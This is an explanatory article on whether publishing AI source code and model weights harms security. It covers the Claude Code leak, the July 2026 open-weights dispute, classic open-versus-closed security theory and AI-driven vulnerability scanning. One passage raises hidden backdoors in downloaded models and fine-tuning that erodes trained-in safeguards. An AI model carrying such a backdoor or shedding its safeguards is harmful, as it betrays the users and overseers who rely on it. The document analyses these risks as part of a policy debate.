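# Security arguments against the open release of AI code and models

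## What is being released, and what does closing it mean?

Some AI developers put their programs and models on the internet for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access. Security arguments against open release hold that some of this material should stay closed because publishing it would help attackers or expose its users. Programmers have argued for decades over whether published code is safer than secret code. People now make many of the same claims about AI models, which differ from ordinary programs in ways that affect the answer.

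In July 2026, the security of openly released AI became a public dispute among the largest American technology companies, after a Chinese firm released a model nearly as good as the best American ones. "Open" and "security" each had several meanings in that dispute, so this section first describes what a company can publish or withhold.

### The parts of an AI product

Anthropic, an American AI company, sells Claude Code, a tool that lets software developers ask for changes to their code in ordinary language. It is a convenient example because an accident in March 2026 made one of its two parts public while the other stayed secret.

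The weights of the model, Claude, stayed secret. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers, using a vast stock of examples, until the output is useful. Kimi K3, the Chinese model behind the July dispute, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. A file of weights contains only numbers, with no instructions that a person could read.

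Claude Code combines the model's weights with a program, which developers call a harness or scaffold, that lets the model work on a user's files. The harness sends the user's request to the model with standing instructions and a list of available tools. If the model's output names an action, such as opening a file or running a test, the harness carries it out, returns the result to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) explains that some of what customers pay for comes from the harness and not from the model. The harness also contains guardrails on the model's behaviour.

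Programmers write a harness as human-readable source code, then build from it the finished version that computers run. Companies with closed products normally ship only the finished version. In March 2026 Anthropic also uploaded its harness's source code to a platform where developers share software. SiliconANGLE (2026) traced the exposure to one stray file in version 2.1.88, a "source map", which links a finished program back to its source code. Around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files became readable, including the logic for how the product uses its tools. Anthropic called it a packaging mistake caused by human error. A competitor could study the harness and imitate it, perhaps with another model inside, but could not run Claude because the weights did not leak.

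Besides the model itself, a developer can release the training code, which produces the weights, and the inference code, which runs them. It can publish either, both or neither. A product's parts can also come from different companies. PBS reported that Anysphere, the San Francisco startup that makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged that it had based its latest product on a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published. A closed product that customers pay for may therefore contain an openly published model.

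Anyone with the source code can read it, look for mistakes and, where the licence allows, change it and run the changed version. Without the source, a user can still watch how the program behaves, and a skilled user can reverse-engineer it, though slowly and incompletely.

Anyone with a model's published weights can copy the model to a private or rented machine, run it without telling the developer, keep confidential data private, and fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that it behaves differently. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the largest open models take substantial computing power and technical skill to run and alter, so being able to download one does not mean being able to use it at home. When a model stays on the provider's servers, the user sends requests and receives answers, and the provider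 can read the requests, refuse some of them, suspend an account, and quickly replace the model.

### Terms

Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006) gives "open source" a stricter meaning than everyday speech does. It states that access to source code is not enough and sets ten conditions for the licence. The licence must let people modify the software and pass it on, and it may not exclude any person, group or field of activity, such as business or genetic research. An open-source licence therefore cannot forbid dangerous uses while permitting the rest.

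Source-available code is code that people can read under a licence that restricts some uses, often commercial ones. Although thousands of strangers could read the leaked Claude Code files, the files are neither open source nor source-available, because the leak gave nobody a licence.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Newspapers and politicians usually call such models "open source", and both Bengio and colleagues and Tse and colleagues object to this. Meta's Llama models illustrate the objection, since Meta publishes the weights and inference code but withholds the training code and attaches restrictive licence terms. Specialists still disagree about which components a developer must release for a model to count as open source.

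A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its provider's servers. Some providers offer only an application, such as a chatbot. Others let customers' programs send requests directly, and some let customers fine-tune the model without giving them the weights.

The remaining terms come from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do something it should not. For example, a program might accept a message without checking its length, so that an overlong message overwrites part of the machine's memory. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, in this case a program that sends the overlong message with harmful instructions at the end. A patch is the corrected code, which protects only those who install it. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the software's maker does not yet know about, and so has had zero days to fix.

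Safeguards are measures meant to stop misuse of a model. Developers train some into the weights, so that the model refuses certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, or staff who watch for suspicious accounts. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained-in safeguards.

### Three arguments that share a name

With the parts separated, "openness is a security risk" turns out to cover at least three claims.

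One argument is that attackers who can read a program's source code can search it for vulnerabilities, so its owner should hide it. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, raised a version of this worry about Claude Code when he told Nolan that the leaked files could reveal undisclosed details of Anthropic's internal systems and help sophisticated attackers get around its safeguards. The risk is to the published software and whoever depends on it.

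Another argument concerns the misuse of released model weights. A model that can find flaws in software, or help with a biological attack, would help a criminal as readily as a researcher. On this view, its developer should keep it on a server, where safeguards apply and someone can cut off an abuser. The worry doesn't depend on the model having flaws, and it grows as the model performs better.

The last argument is that downloading a model can put the user at risk. A model from an untrusted source may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that its maker can trigger later. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (July 2026) described a push within the US government to draw attention to possible backdoors and weak security in Chinese models. Tse and colleagues also include accidents under this heading, such as when further training on harmless data weakens a model's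 safeguards, or when a flaw in one popular model passes to every product that companies build on it.

| Argument | What it seeks to protect | From whom | What secrecy is supposed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the code | The software, its users and their data | Attackers who search code for vulnerabilities | Make flaws harder to find |
| Withhold the weights | Anyone whom misuse of the model could harm | People who would use the model in an attack | Keep the model behind the provider's safeguards and monitoring |
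| Beware of the download | The person or company running the model | A dishonest maker, someone who altered the copy, or plain accident | Little in itself; the usual advice is to rent a model from a trusted provider, which can repair it |

The bottom row fits the table badly. The arguments for hiding code and withholding weights are reasons for a developer not to publish. The warning about downloads is a reason for a customer not to use something already published, and the proposed remedy is to rely on a trusted supplier. A closed model from a distrusted supplier would raise much the same fear.

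Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others. For instance, on 23 July 2026, British and American government testers published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyber operations and placed it significantly below other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). That result is relevant to fears about criminal use of the model, but it doesn't show whether the model contains a backdoor.

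### The exchange of July 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than its rivals, and American companies were already turning to Chinese open-weight models to save money. Axios reported that within days, officials in Washington were reviving proposals their colleagues had blocked the year before. One would have put Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, a Commerce Department register that effectively cuts a company off from American customers without a licence. Another would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, responded on 19 July by accusing the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

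The administration's public position, later that week, was narrower. It endorsed open-weight models in general and accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation (training its own model on Fable's outputs). Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, called distillation legitimate when developers use it to make smaller, more efficient models, and unacceptable when a company does it covertly and on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would consider sanctions and Entity List designations. This complaint is about theft, and it would apply whether or not Moonshot had published its weights.

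On Friday 24 July, a group of companies responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It launched with 25 signatures, including those of Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in what Fortune (2026) identified as his first post on X. The signatories argue that the United States should promote open-weight models, not prohibit them, because they spread the benefits of AI, keep the market competitive and can make AI safer. They concede that "open weights carry real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of weights after release and cannot easily trace modified versions. The letter does not mention China or Moonshot, as Shepard (2026) observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*.

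Support grew quickly. Google and OpenAI, which had at first held back, signed over the weekend. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reported 235 companies on 2 August, and Microsoft later reported more than 270 and closed the list. The long version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also includes Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

That absence led Sacks and others to accuse Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on Monday 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published: "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He argues that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and that governments should identify dangerous models, open or closed, through mandatory testing before release. He also supports controls on chip exports and action against large-scale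 distillation. He agrees with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control, but disputes their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

Amodei and the signatories were arguing mainly about misuse, which is the argument for withholding weights. Amodei does not mention backdoors or the secrecy of source code. The signatories mention source code only as an analogy. They write that open-source software showed that transparency can be more secure than obscurity, and they expect the same of AI models. Amodei's gravest worry, which is separate from all three arguments, is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. He says that whether models have open weights is irrelevant to that danger, since the most dangerous model might be one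 that a state trains in secret for its own army.

The government has so far not restricted open models. In early August the White House settled on a framework under which companies may voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. Its text rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), but it does not settle the question of Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that by 20 November officials were considering a milder step, requiring American companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models, which might discourage the practice without a new restriction.

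## Does publishing source code make software less secure?

When Claude Code's source became public in March 2026, people feared that attackers would search it for weaknesses. Defenders can read public code too, so the effect on security depends on which side gains more. Cryptographers and programmers argued over this long before AI coding tools existed. Most of their slogans come from three texts, which people often quote to support broader claims than the texts contain.

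### What the classic texts claim

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a cipher that army officers could use in the field. One is that the system must not need secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. Another is that users can change the key whenever they like. The key is the short secret, such as a word, that determines how the cipher scrambles a given message. Kerckhoffs wanted to stop hiding the apparatus, meaning the tables, code books and machines, because too many people would hold these and any battle might expose them. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

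His rule covers ciphers with secret keys that a large organisation uses for a long time. He allowed that many ingenious schemes would do for a few people exchanging letters for a short time. *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), explains why keys make better secrets than methods. People can use different keys in different places, which limits the damage when one leaks. A designer can also calculate how much work it takes to guess a random key, but nobody can predict how hard it will be for an enemy to guess a design.

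Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, quote Kerckhoffs in a general argument against relying on hidden designs. Kerckhoffs supports part of that argument, since a company has built its product badly if the product becomes unsafe once a stranger sees the code. But it doesn't follow that the company should publish the code. Most flaws in ordinary programs are accidents unrelated to keys, and Kerckhoffs didn't address whether publication would get them fixed before someone exploited them.

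Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder brought the idea into computing in 1975. "Open design" is one of eight principles they proposed for the mechanisms that control who may read or change stored information. They wrote that such a mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, not on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Many reviewers can then examine it without weakening it, and a sceptical user can check that it is good enough. They also thought it unrealistic to keep the design of any widely distributed system secret. In a footnote, they acknowledged that not everyone agreed, especially in military circles, where some argued that a secret design makes a break-in harder and the intruder more likely to be caught. Saltzer and Schroeder did not claim that published programs contain fewer flaws.

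Eric Raymond, a programmer, studied how Linus Torvalds ran Linux, an operating system that volunteers developed over the internet. Raymond's *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, contains the slogan "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which he named Linus's law. His longer version says that if a program has a large enough base of testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. People bring different tools and habits to the work, so a bug that baffles one person may be plain to another. Torvalds added that finding a problem is usually harder than fixing it.

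Raymond does not discuss security in that chapter, and the process he describes works less well for security flaws than for other bugs. His testers report faults they encounter while using the program. Saltzer and Schroeder had already noted that ordinary users seldom encounter security flaws, because they do not try to do what the program should forbid. Someone therefore has to look for these flaws deliberately. Publishing code also does not by itself attract the large base of testers that Raymond's law requires.

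### Anderson's symmetry result

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, used the mathematics of software reliability to examine what happens if source code helps attackers and defenders equally. He concluded that, in the long run and under idealised conditions, open and closed code are equally secure.

Suppose a large program has many bugs, and that bug number i has a rate Eᵢ, the chance that an hour of random testing triggers it. The probability that the bug is still there after t hours is e^(−Eᵢt). Adding up the bugs that remain, each weighted by its rate, gives the program's failure rate:

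E(t) = Σ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt)

After 1,000 hours, testers have almost certainly found a bug that appears every ten hours. They have almost certainly missed one that appears once in a million hours, but it rarely causes trouble. After t hours of testing, most of the remaining danger comes from bugs with rates near 1/t. If the program has about as many bugs at each order of magnitude of difficulty, then roughly the same number, K, will have rates near 1/t whatever t is. Each contributes about 1/t, so the failure rate is about K/t. K is lower when the original code is better.

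Anderson's appendix also derives a ceiling on the failure rate E that does not depend on how the difficulties are spread. If N is the number of bugs left and testers remove bugs at the rate E, then N + Et changes at the rate −E + E + t(dE/dt) = t(dE/dt). This is negative because the failure rate falls as bugs disappear. N + Et therefore never exceeds N₀, the number of bugs at the start, so E never exceeds N₀/t.

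Suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If only attackers lack the source, their success rate falls to K/(λt). But if the testers also lacked it, their t hours of testing were worth only t/λ hours with the source, so the attackers' rate is K/(λ × t/λ) = K/t, the same as when the source is open.

If people with the source code have tested a program with K = 10 for 100,000 hours, an attacker who also has the source finds a flaw every 10,000 hours on average. A later version of the paper, Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, cites an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5 for mature systems. With λ = 5, testing for 100,000 hours without the source finds only as many bugs as 20,000 hours with it. An attacker with the source would then find a remaining bug every 2,000 hours on average, but an attacker without it works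 at a fifth of the speed and so still needs 10,000 hours.

Vendors of closed software can test it with the source code, which seems to break the symmetry. Anderson replies that outsiders soon do far more testing than staff. If staff test for s hours with the source and outsiders test for o hours without it, attackers find flaws at a rate of K/(λs + o), compared with K/(s + o) if the code is open. With 10,000 staff hours and 90,000 outside hours, an attacker needs 14,000 hours to find a flaw in closed code and 10,000 in open code. With 990,000 outside hours, the figures are 104,000 and 100,000, so keeping the code closed gives almost no advantage.

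### Where the symmetry breaks

Anderson's result that open and closed software are equally secure requires many independent bugs, testers who find them at random, and fixes that take effect as soon as someone finds the bug. He did not conclude that the two are equally secure in practice. He offered the result as a way to locate the differences that matter, since anyone who thinks openness helps attackers or defenders more must identify which of these conditions fails.

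The table shows how many hours an attacker needs to find one flaw when one condition in the worked example is changed at a time. A higher number means safer software.

| What changes | Open code | Closed code | Safer |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 10,000 | Neither |
| Source makes defenders 10 times faster, attackers 5 times | 10,000 | 5,000 | Open |
| Source makes attackers 10 times faster, defenders 5 times | 10,000 | 20,000 | Closed |
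| Publication doubles the hours of testing | 20,000 | 10,000 | Open |
| Programmers write better code for public view, halving K | 20,000 | 10,000 | Open |
| Users install no fixes, so only 10,000 hours of staff testing before release count | 1,000 | 5,000 | Closed |

Defenders may well gain more from source code than attackers do, because they need to understand a bug well enough to repair it, while an attacker needs only one way in. People who expect strangers to read their code may also write it more carefully. Anderson tried to estimate such effects by comparing Windows with Linux in the early 2000s, when each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so by the K/t formula it should have been that much more reliable. Since it clearly wasn't, he surmised that better code or better testing had compensated for Linux's smaller user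 base. The inference is loose, because the number of reported flaws also depends on how many people look for them and how willing they are to report them.

Access to source code helps attackers more when speed matters. If a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can search the Linux source to see whether it applies. Finding out whether it works on Windows takes longer, because the attacker has to build test cases. Source code also makes it easy to see which parts are new, and experienced testers know that most bugs are in recently added code.

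Attackers' motivation matters to the choice between open and closed code only if openness affects it. If attackers spend 50,000 hours on the example program, they find about five flaws whether it is open or closed, and if they spend 100,000 hours, they find about ten. Openness might increase motivation because public code is convenient to study, but Anderson thought that many people were more hostile to closed-source Windows, partly because an exploit for it gave access to more machines. Hostile outsiders can also be the best testers if they report what they find.

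Attackers have an advantage whether or not the code is public, because they need to find only one bug. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, or 0.1% of the total, and so will almost certainly miss the one the attacker found. On these assumptions, extra reviewers help little unless there are enough of them to find all the bugs.

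Slow repair strengthens the case for keeping source code closed. On a device that nobody updates, testing after release protects no one, so open code helps only attackers. Where users do update, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw that was fixed, but this takes longer without the source. If, for example, it takes 10 hours with the source and 50 without it, users who take 30 days to install the fix are exposed for 710 hours with open code and 670 with closed code, a small difference. Users who take two days are exposed for 38 hours with open code and not at all with closed code. AI tools that find bugs and analyse fixes could change all of these figures.

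Vendors can also be slow to fix bugs, and secrecy makes delay easier. Anderson's team had often seen makers of security products keep quiet about bugs until television coverage or other publicity forced them to act. One vendor spent a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame. For about twenty years, few people outside the payment industry paid attention to the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had kept away people who might have found the weaknesses while there was still time to redesign the product.

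This theory's dependence on repair is also one reason to be careful about applying it to AI models. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Open-Access AI* (2024) that outsiders who find a fault in published weights often cannot trace its cause or contribute a fix as they could with source code.

### When attackers can try again

Anderson's formula treats an attack as a long search, but some defences rely on surprise, and secrecy has a different value for them. Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security in the Clinton White House, asked why programmers dismissed "security through obscurity" while soldiers took secrecy for granted.

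Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but if that person survives, or friends hear the fall, the next trespasser walks around it. Secrecy therefore loses its value when attackers can strike repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. The owner can restore some of the surprise by moving the pit.

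Software on sale to the public meets all three conditions. Swire imagines a program with twelve possible routes of attack, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. Trying one would be foolish for someone with a single copy, but someone with many copies can keep trying routes on new copies until one works, then post it online. A hacker at home loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, unlike an army attacking a walled city.

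Swire makes an exception for surveillance. A trespasser who falls into a pit discovers it, but one who walks past a hidden camera learns nothing, so a defender's detection methods can stay secret through many attacks. The distinction applies to products such as Claude Code, whose customers already had the finished program on their own machines and could experiment with it as often as they liked. The leak therefore mostly saved them time rather than revealing things they could not have found themselves. Publishing the rules a provider uses to spot suspicious accounts on its servers would reveal more, because outsiders cannot easily work those out by trial and error.

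Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, turned these ideas into a grid based on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The open-source approach is right when disclosure mainly helps defenders, and the military approach is right when it mainly helps attackers. If disclosure helps both a great deal, the owner has to weigh the help to each side and may share the information with selected people. If it helps neither, the information is effectively public already.

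How much disclosure helps defenders depends partly on how they are organised. An army knows who its members are, can tell only them about a weakness, and can order them to fix it. The maker of a popular program has to reach millions of strangers, cannot do so without also informing attackers, and cannot make anyone install a fix. Swire concludes that disclosure does more good in the software maker's situation. He also thinks that open-source advocates overstate their case, because disclosure sometimes does tip off attackers and does not always lead to a better design or reach the people who need to act. Princeton CITP replied that cryptographers and soldiers differ less than he supposed. A navy has to keep a troopship's route secret because it cannot encrypt the ship, while programmers usually have a better secret to rely on.

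### What researchers have counted

Theory alone does not settle how large these effects are. Studies that predate AI bug-finding tools partly answer the question, and their results are evidence against the strongest version of Linus's law.

Flaws in public code can go undetected for years. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, cites research by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter on OpenBSD, an open-source operating system known for its developers' attention to security. Vulnerabilities already in the code when the study period began had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter also found that reports of these old flaws became rarer over seven and a half years, as expected if testing gradually uses up the supply. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* (2020) describes a broader survey of active projects in six collections of reusable code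 on GitHub, where vulnerabilities went undetected for four years on average. Both results count against the idea that bugs in public code are found quickly, but neither compares open code with closed code, where flaws may last just as long.

Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested Linus's law in 2009. They used change records from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, as distributed in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, to count how many developers had worked on each file. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a known vulnerability as files changed by fewer. This is a correlation, and important or complicated files probably attract both more developers and more attackers. The study also counted only people who edited the code, not those who just read it. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple belief that more contributors make code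 safer, since each one can add bugs as well as find them.

*Increasing software security through open source or closed source development?*, by Schryen and Rich, provides the best early evidence comparing open and closed software. They collected published vulnerabilities and patches for 17 widely used packages, including operating systems, databases, web browsers, email programs and office software. Whether the source was open explained neither how severe the flaws were nor how vendors handled patches, and Schryen and Rich suggest in their subtitle that people had been asking the wrong question. Severity depended on the type of application, and patching depended on the policy of the particular developer.

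That is roughly what Anderson's theory would predict, but it doesn't confirm the theory. A count of published vulnerabilities misses those that nobody has found, that only attackers know about, or that a closed vendor has quietly fixed. The seventeen packages also differ in age, size and purpose, so many other explanations are possible. Anderson had proposed the cleaner test of following a program that has split into an open and a closed version. Schryen and Rich's result implies that a buyer should look at how a developer has handled past flaws before looking at the licence.

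### Heartbleed and xz

Two famous failures of open-source security had different causes. Heartbleed was an accidental flaw that reviewers missed, while the xz backdoor came from a deliberate attack on the code's maintainers.

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a free program that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. One OpenSSL feature let a computer check that a connection was still alive by sending a short message and asking for it back. The sender also stated the message's length, and OpenSSL did not check that the length was correct. An attacker could send a single word, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive the word followed by whatever came next in the server's memory. That might include passwords or the server's private encryption key, the one thing Kerckhoffs said must stay secret.

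The Heartbleed bug had been in public releases of OpenSSL since March 2012 and was disclosed in April 2014. Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish company, found it independently. Mehta was auditing the source code, while the Codenomicon engineers were improving a tool that tests programs from the outside by sending them unusual messages. An attacker could have used the second method on a closed product. Anyone could read the source during those two years, but very few people were paid to do so, which fits an older objection quoted by Schryen: "Sure, the source code is available. But is anyone reading it?" OpenSSL was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, though some of the richest companies in the world depended on it.

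The xz attack took more patience. xz is a file-compression program included in many versions of Linux. Its long-time maintainer was a volunteer with little spare time. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful contributions in 2021, while other accounts complained about the slow pace and pressed the maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan eventually gained authority to publish new versions. Two versions released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let its author take control of certain Linux machines over the internet.

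Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered the xz backdoor by accident in March 2024. He noticed that remote logins on a test machine were using too much computing power and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March. By then the compromised versions had reached several test editions of Linux, but not the stable editions that most servers run.

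A careful reader of the public code could easily have missed the backdoor. Jia Tan had disguised most of it as damaged test files, and the instructions that activated it were in the packages that Linux distributors downloaded but not in the online repository where people normally read the source. The attack exploited the decision to give a stranger control of the project, which is separate from the decision to publish its code. The developers of SQLite, a widely used database, for example, publish all their code but accept almost no outside contributions.

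Companies that keep their source code closed face the same kind of attack, though the attackers get in by other routes. Intruders who had broken into SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, put a backdoor into official updates released between March and June 2020, and about 18,000 customers downloaded them. The security firm FireEye found the backdoor only in December, while investigating a breach of its own network. Customers could not have checked the source code, although, as with xz, the source they would most naturally have checked did not contain the malicious code, because the intruders had added it while the company's machines were building the finished program.

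## Has AI bug-finding changed the case for hiding code?

The studies that compare open with closed software were done when finding a serious flaw usually took a skilled person days or weeks. By early 2026 AI models could do much of that work cheaply, and some organisations decided that letting strangers read their code had become too risky. The best known is Cal.com, which sells appointment-booking software.

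### Cal.com closes its code

For five years, anyone could read Cal.com's source code and run a private copy of the product. The company's co-founder and chief executive ended this on 14 April 2026. Pumfleet (2026) gave security as the only reason in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*.

Pumfleet argued that breaking into an application once took an experienced hacker a lot of time, and that people don't have the patience to check everything. An AI model, however, can work through a whole public codebase systematically. He wrote that publishing code is increasingly like giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". Cal.com could use the same tools on its own code, but he complained that each commercial scanner reports different vulnerabilities, so a company can't use any of them to establish whether its software is safe.

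Pumfleet repeated the point at a conference in May. Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, shared the stage with him and published the transcript as *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (2026). Pumfleet added that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, might be able to break his code completely, and that he had no good way to prepare without access to it.

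Cal.com did release a version of its code, called Cal.diy, under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. According to It's FOSS's *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software*, one person can use it to set up bookings, connect calendars and hold video meetings, but it lacks team and organisation features, single sign-on, automated workflows and the analytics dashboard. Its documentation recommends it only for personal, non-production use, and the community maintains it without official support from Cal.com. FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* reports that the commercial product now has a proprietary licence and that outsiders can't read its code.

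Pumfleet also disclosed that the code running on Cal.com's servers already differed greatly from the public version, with major rewrites of the parts that handle logins and data. That helps his case, because attackers can learn less about the current product from old copies of the public code. But if the most sensitive parts already differed, the public code was already a poor guide for attackers before Cal.com withdrew it, and closing it removed less risk than the announcement implies.

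### Discourse's reply

Discourse makes forum software that more than 22,000 communities use, and it has published its code since 2013. Soon after Cal.com's announcement, Discourse said it would keep its code open and described its use of AI scanners in enough detail to test Pumfleet's complaint about them.

A scan takes several days. The model first goes through hundreds of controllers, the parts of the program that respond to users' requests, and lists suspected flaws in each. For every suspected flaw, an AI agent has to write a failing test, a small piece of code that checks for the correct behaviour and fails while the flaw exists. The agent runs the test in an isolated, working copy of Discourse. Staff look only at flaws that a test has confirmed, and they usually get a draft fix too.

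One monthly release fixed 50 security issues that Discourse had found through such scans. A full scan would cost about $2,000 at retail prices, but about $50 on a $200-a-month subscription, because AI companies heavily subsidise subscriptions. The year before, Discourse spent tens of thousands of dollars on outside security reviews that it now considers much worse.

If one scanner reports a flaw and another doesn't, a failing test shows whether the flaw is real. The test can't reveal flaws that every scanner has missed, but the overlap between the scanners' findings gives a rough idea of how many there are. Suppose one scanner finds 50 real flaws, a second finds 40, and 10 appear on both lists. The second scanner found a fifth of the first one's flaws. If it finds a fifth of all flaws, its 40 finds suggest a total of about 200. The two scanners together have found 80, which leaves about 120.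 Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The true number of flaws is probably higher, since some are hard for both scanners to find.

Pumfleet was therefore right to be alarmed by the disagreement, if the scanners were reporting real flaws. But the obvious response is to run more scanners and fix what they find, and Cal.com could do that whether its code was public or private.

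Discourse, which suspected that Cal.com's real reasons were commercial, also argued that closing the code of a web application hides less than people think. Much of the application runs in the user's browser, where anyone can inspect it. Attackers can also study the interfaces that other programs use to reach the server, and learn from how the running service responds. Closing the repository hides the server code from attackers, but also from outside researchers who would have reported flaws.

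Discourse's figures are better evidence that AI helps defenders than that openness helps them. Its own staff ran the scans that led to the 50 fixes, and a closed company could run the same scans at the same price. The argument for openness therefore depends on what outsiders add. Discourse says hundreds of outside developers have contributed security patches over 13 years, but it doesn't say how many flaws its staff would have missed without them.

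### Finding flaws without the source

Cal.com's critics often replied that AI no longer needs source code to find bugs. There is good evidence for this when a company gives customers the compiled program. In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) tested AI agents on 64 vulnerable functions in parts of Windows, using only the compiled files. A system they built for the task found all 64. The general coding agents Codex and Claude Code found 61 and 49, and the best conventional analysis tool found at most 35.

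Confirming the flaws was harder. The specialised system demonstrated 67.5% of them by triggering a crash, while the two coding agents in their ordinary configuration demonstrated none. The agents did much better once the researchers gave them tools for examining and running compiled programs. Outside the test set, the specialised system found 39 vulnerabilities that were new to Microsoft, which paid $203,000 in rewards for them.

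Anthropic reported similar results in April. Its staff had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs and search the reconstruction for flaws, checking each against the original program. They found vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems this way. Anthropic has an interest in reporting impressive results, but Lee and colleagues' rewards from Microsoft support the same conclusion. Both studies show that AI can find flaws without the source code, but neither measured how much longer the work took without it, so it is unclear how much hiding code still helps.

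Hiding source code protects a hosted service more than it protects software that customers install. Anyone can examine the compiled code in a copy of Windows, but Cal.com runs most of its product on its own servers, so an outsider has neither the source code nor the compiled program for that part. FOSS Force supported its criticism of Cal.com with the story of an AI model that found a bug in machine code printed in 1986, but that example is weak evidence about a program the attacker can't obtain.

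Obscurity can also slow AI down when attackers have the code. In *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 40 real applications to make them confusing to analyse without changing how they worked. Four AI agents then found 52 to 61% fewer of the flaws. Attackers may adapt, however. Anthropic warned that defences which only make an attack tedious may become much weaker, because a model working at scale gets through tedious steps quickly.

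### More flaws than people to fix them

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix bugs, as Mozilla has done with its open-source browser, Firefox. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month during 2025. Mythos Preview had found 271 of them, all fixed in version 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as highly severe. AI found one bug that was 15 years old and another that was 20, even though the code had been public all that time and Mozilla's staff and outside researchers had tested the browser extensively.

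Mozilla uses a method similar to Discourse's. It tells a model that a particular file contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test that triggers it. Outside researchers had reported several ways of getting from the part of the browser that displays web pages into the more privileged part, all using a similar trick, and Mozilla had changed the browser's design to block them all. The logs showed that the model tried this kind of attack many times and failed because of that change.

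Vendors don't have to publish their code to benefit from AI scanning, and companies with closed code have also released more fixes. According to Anthropic, a recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times the usual number of patches, and Microsoft expected its monthly number of patches to keep growing.

People still have to deal with the flaws AI finds. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases over what Mozilla describes as long days. Most open-source projects have far fewer people. OpenSSL before Heartbleed, for example, would have struggled to handle 50 confirmed flaws in a month.

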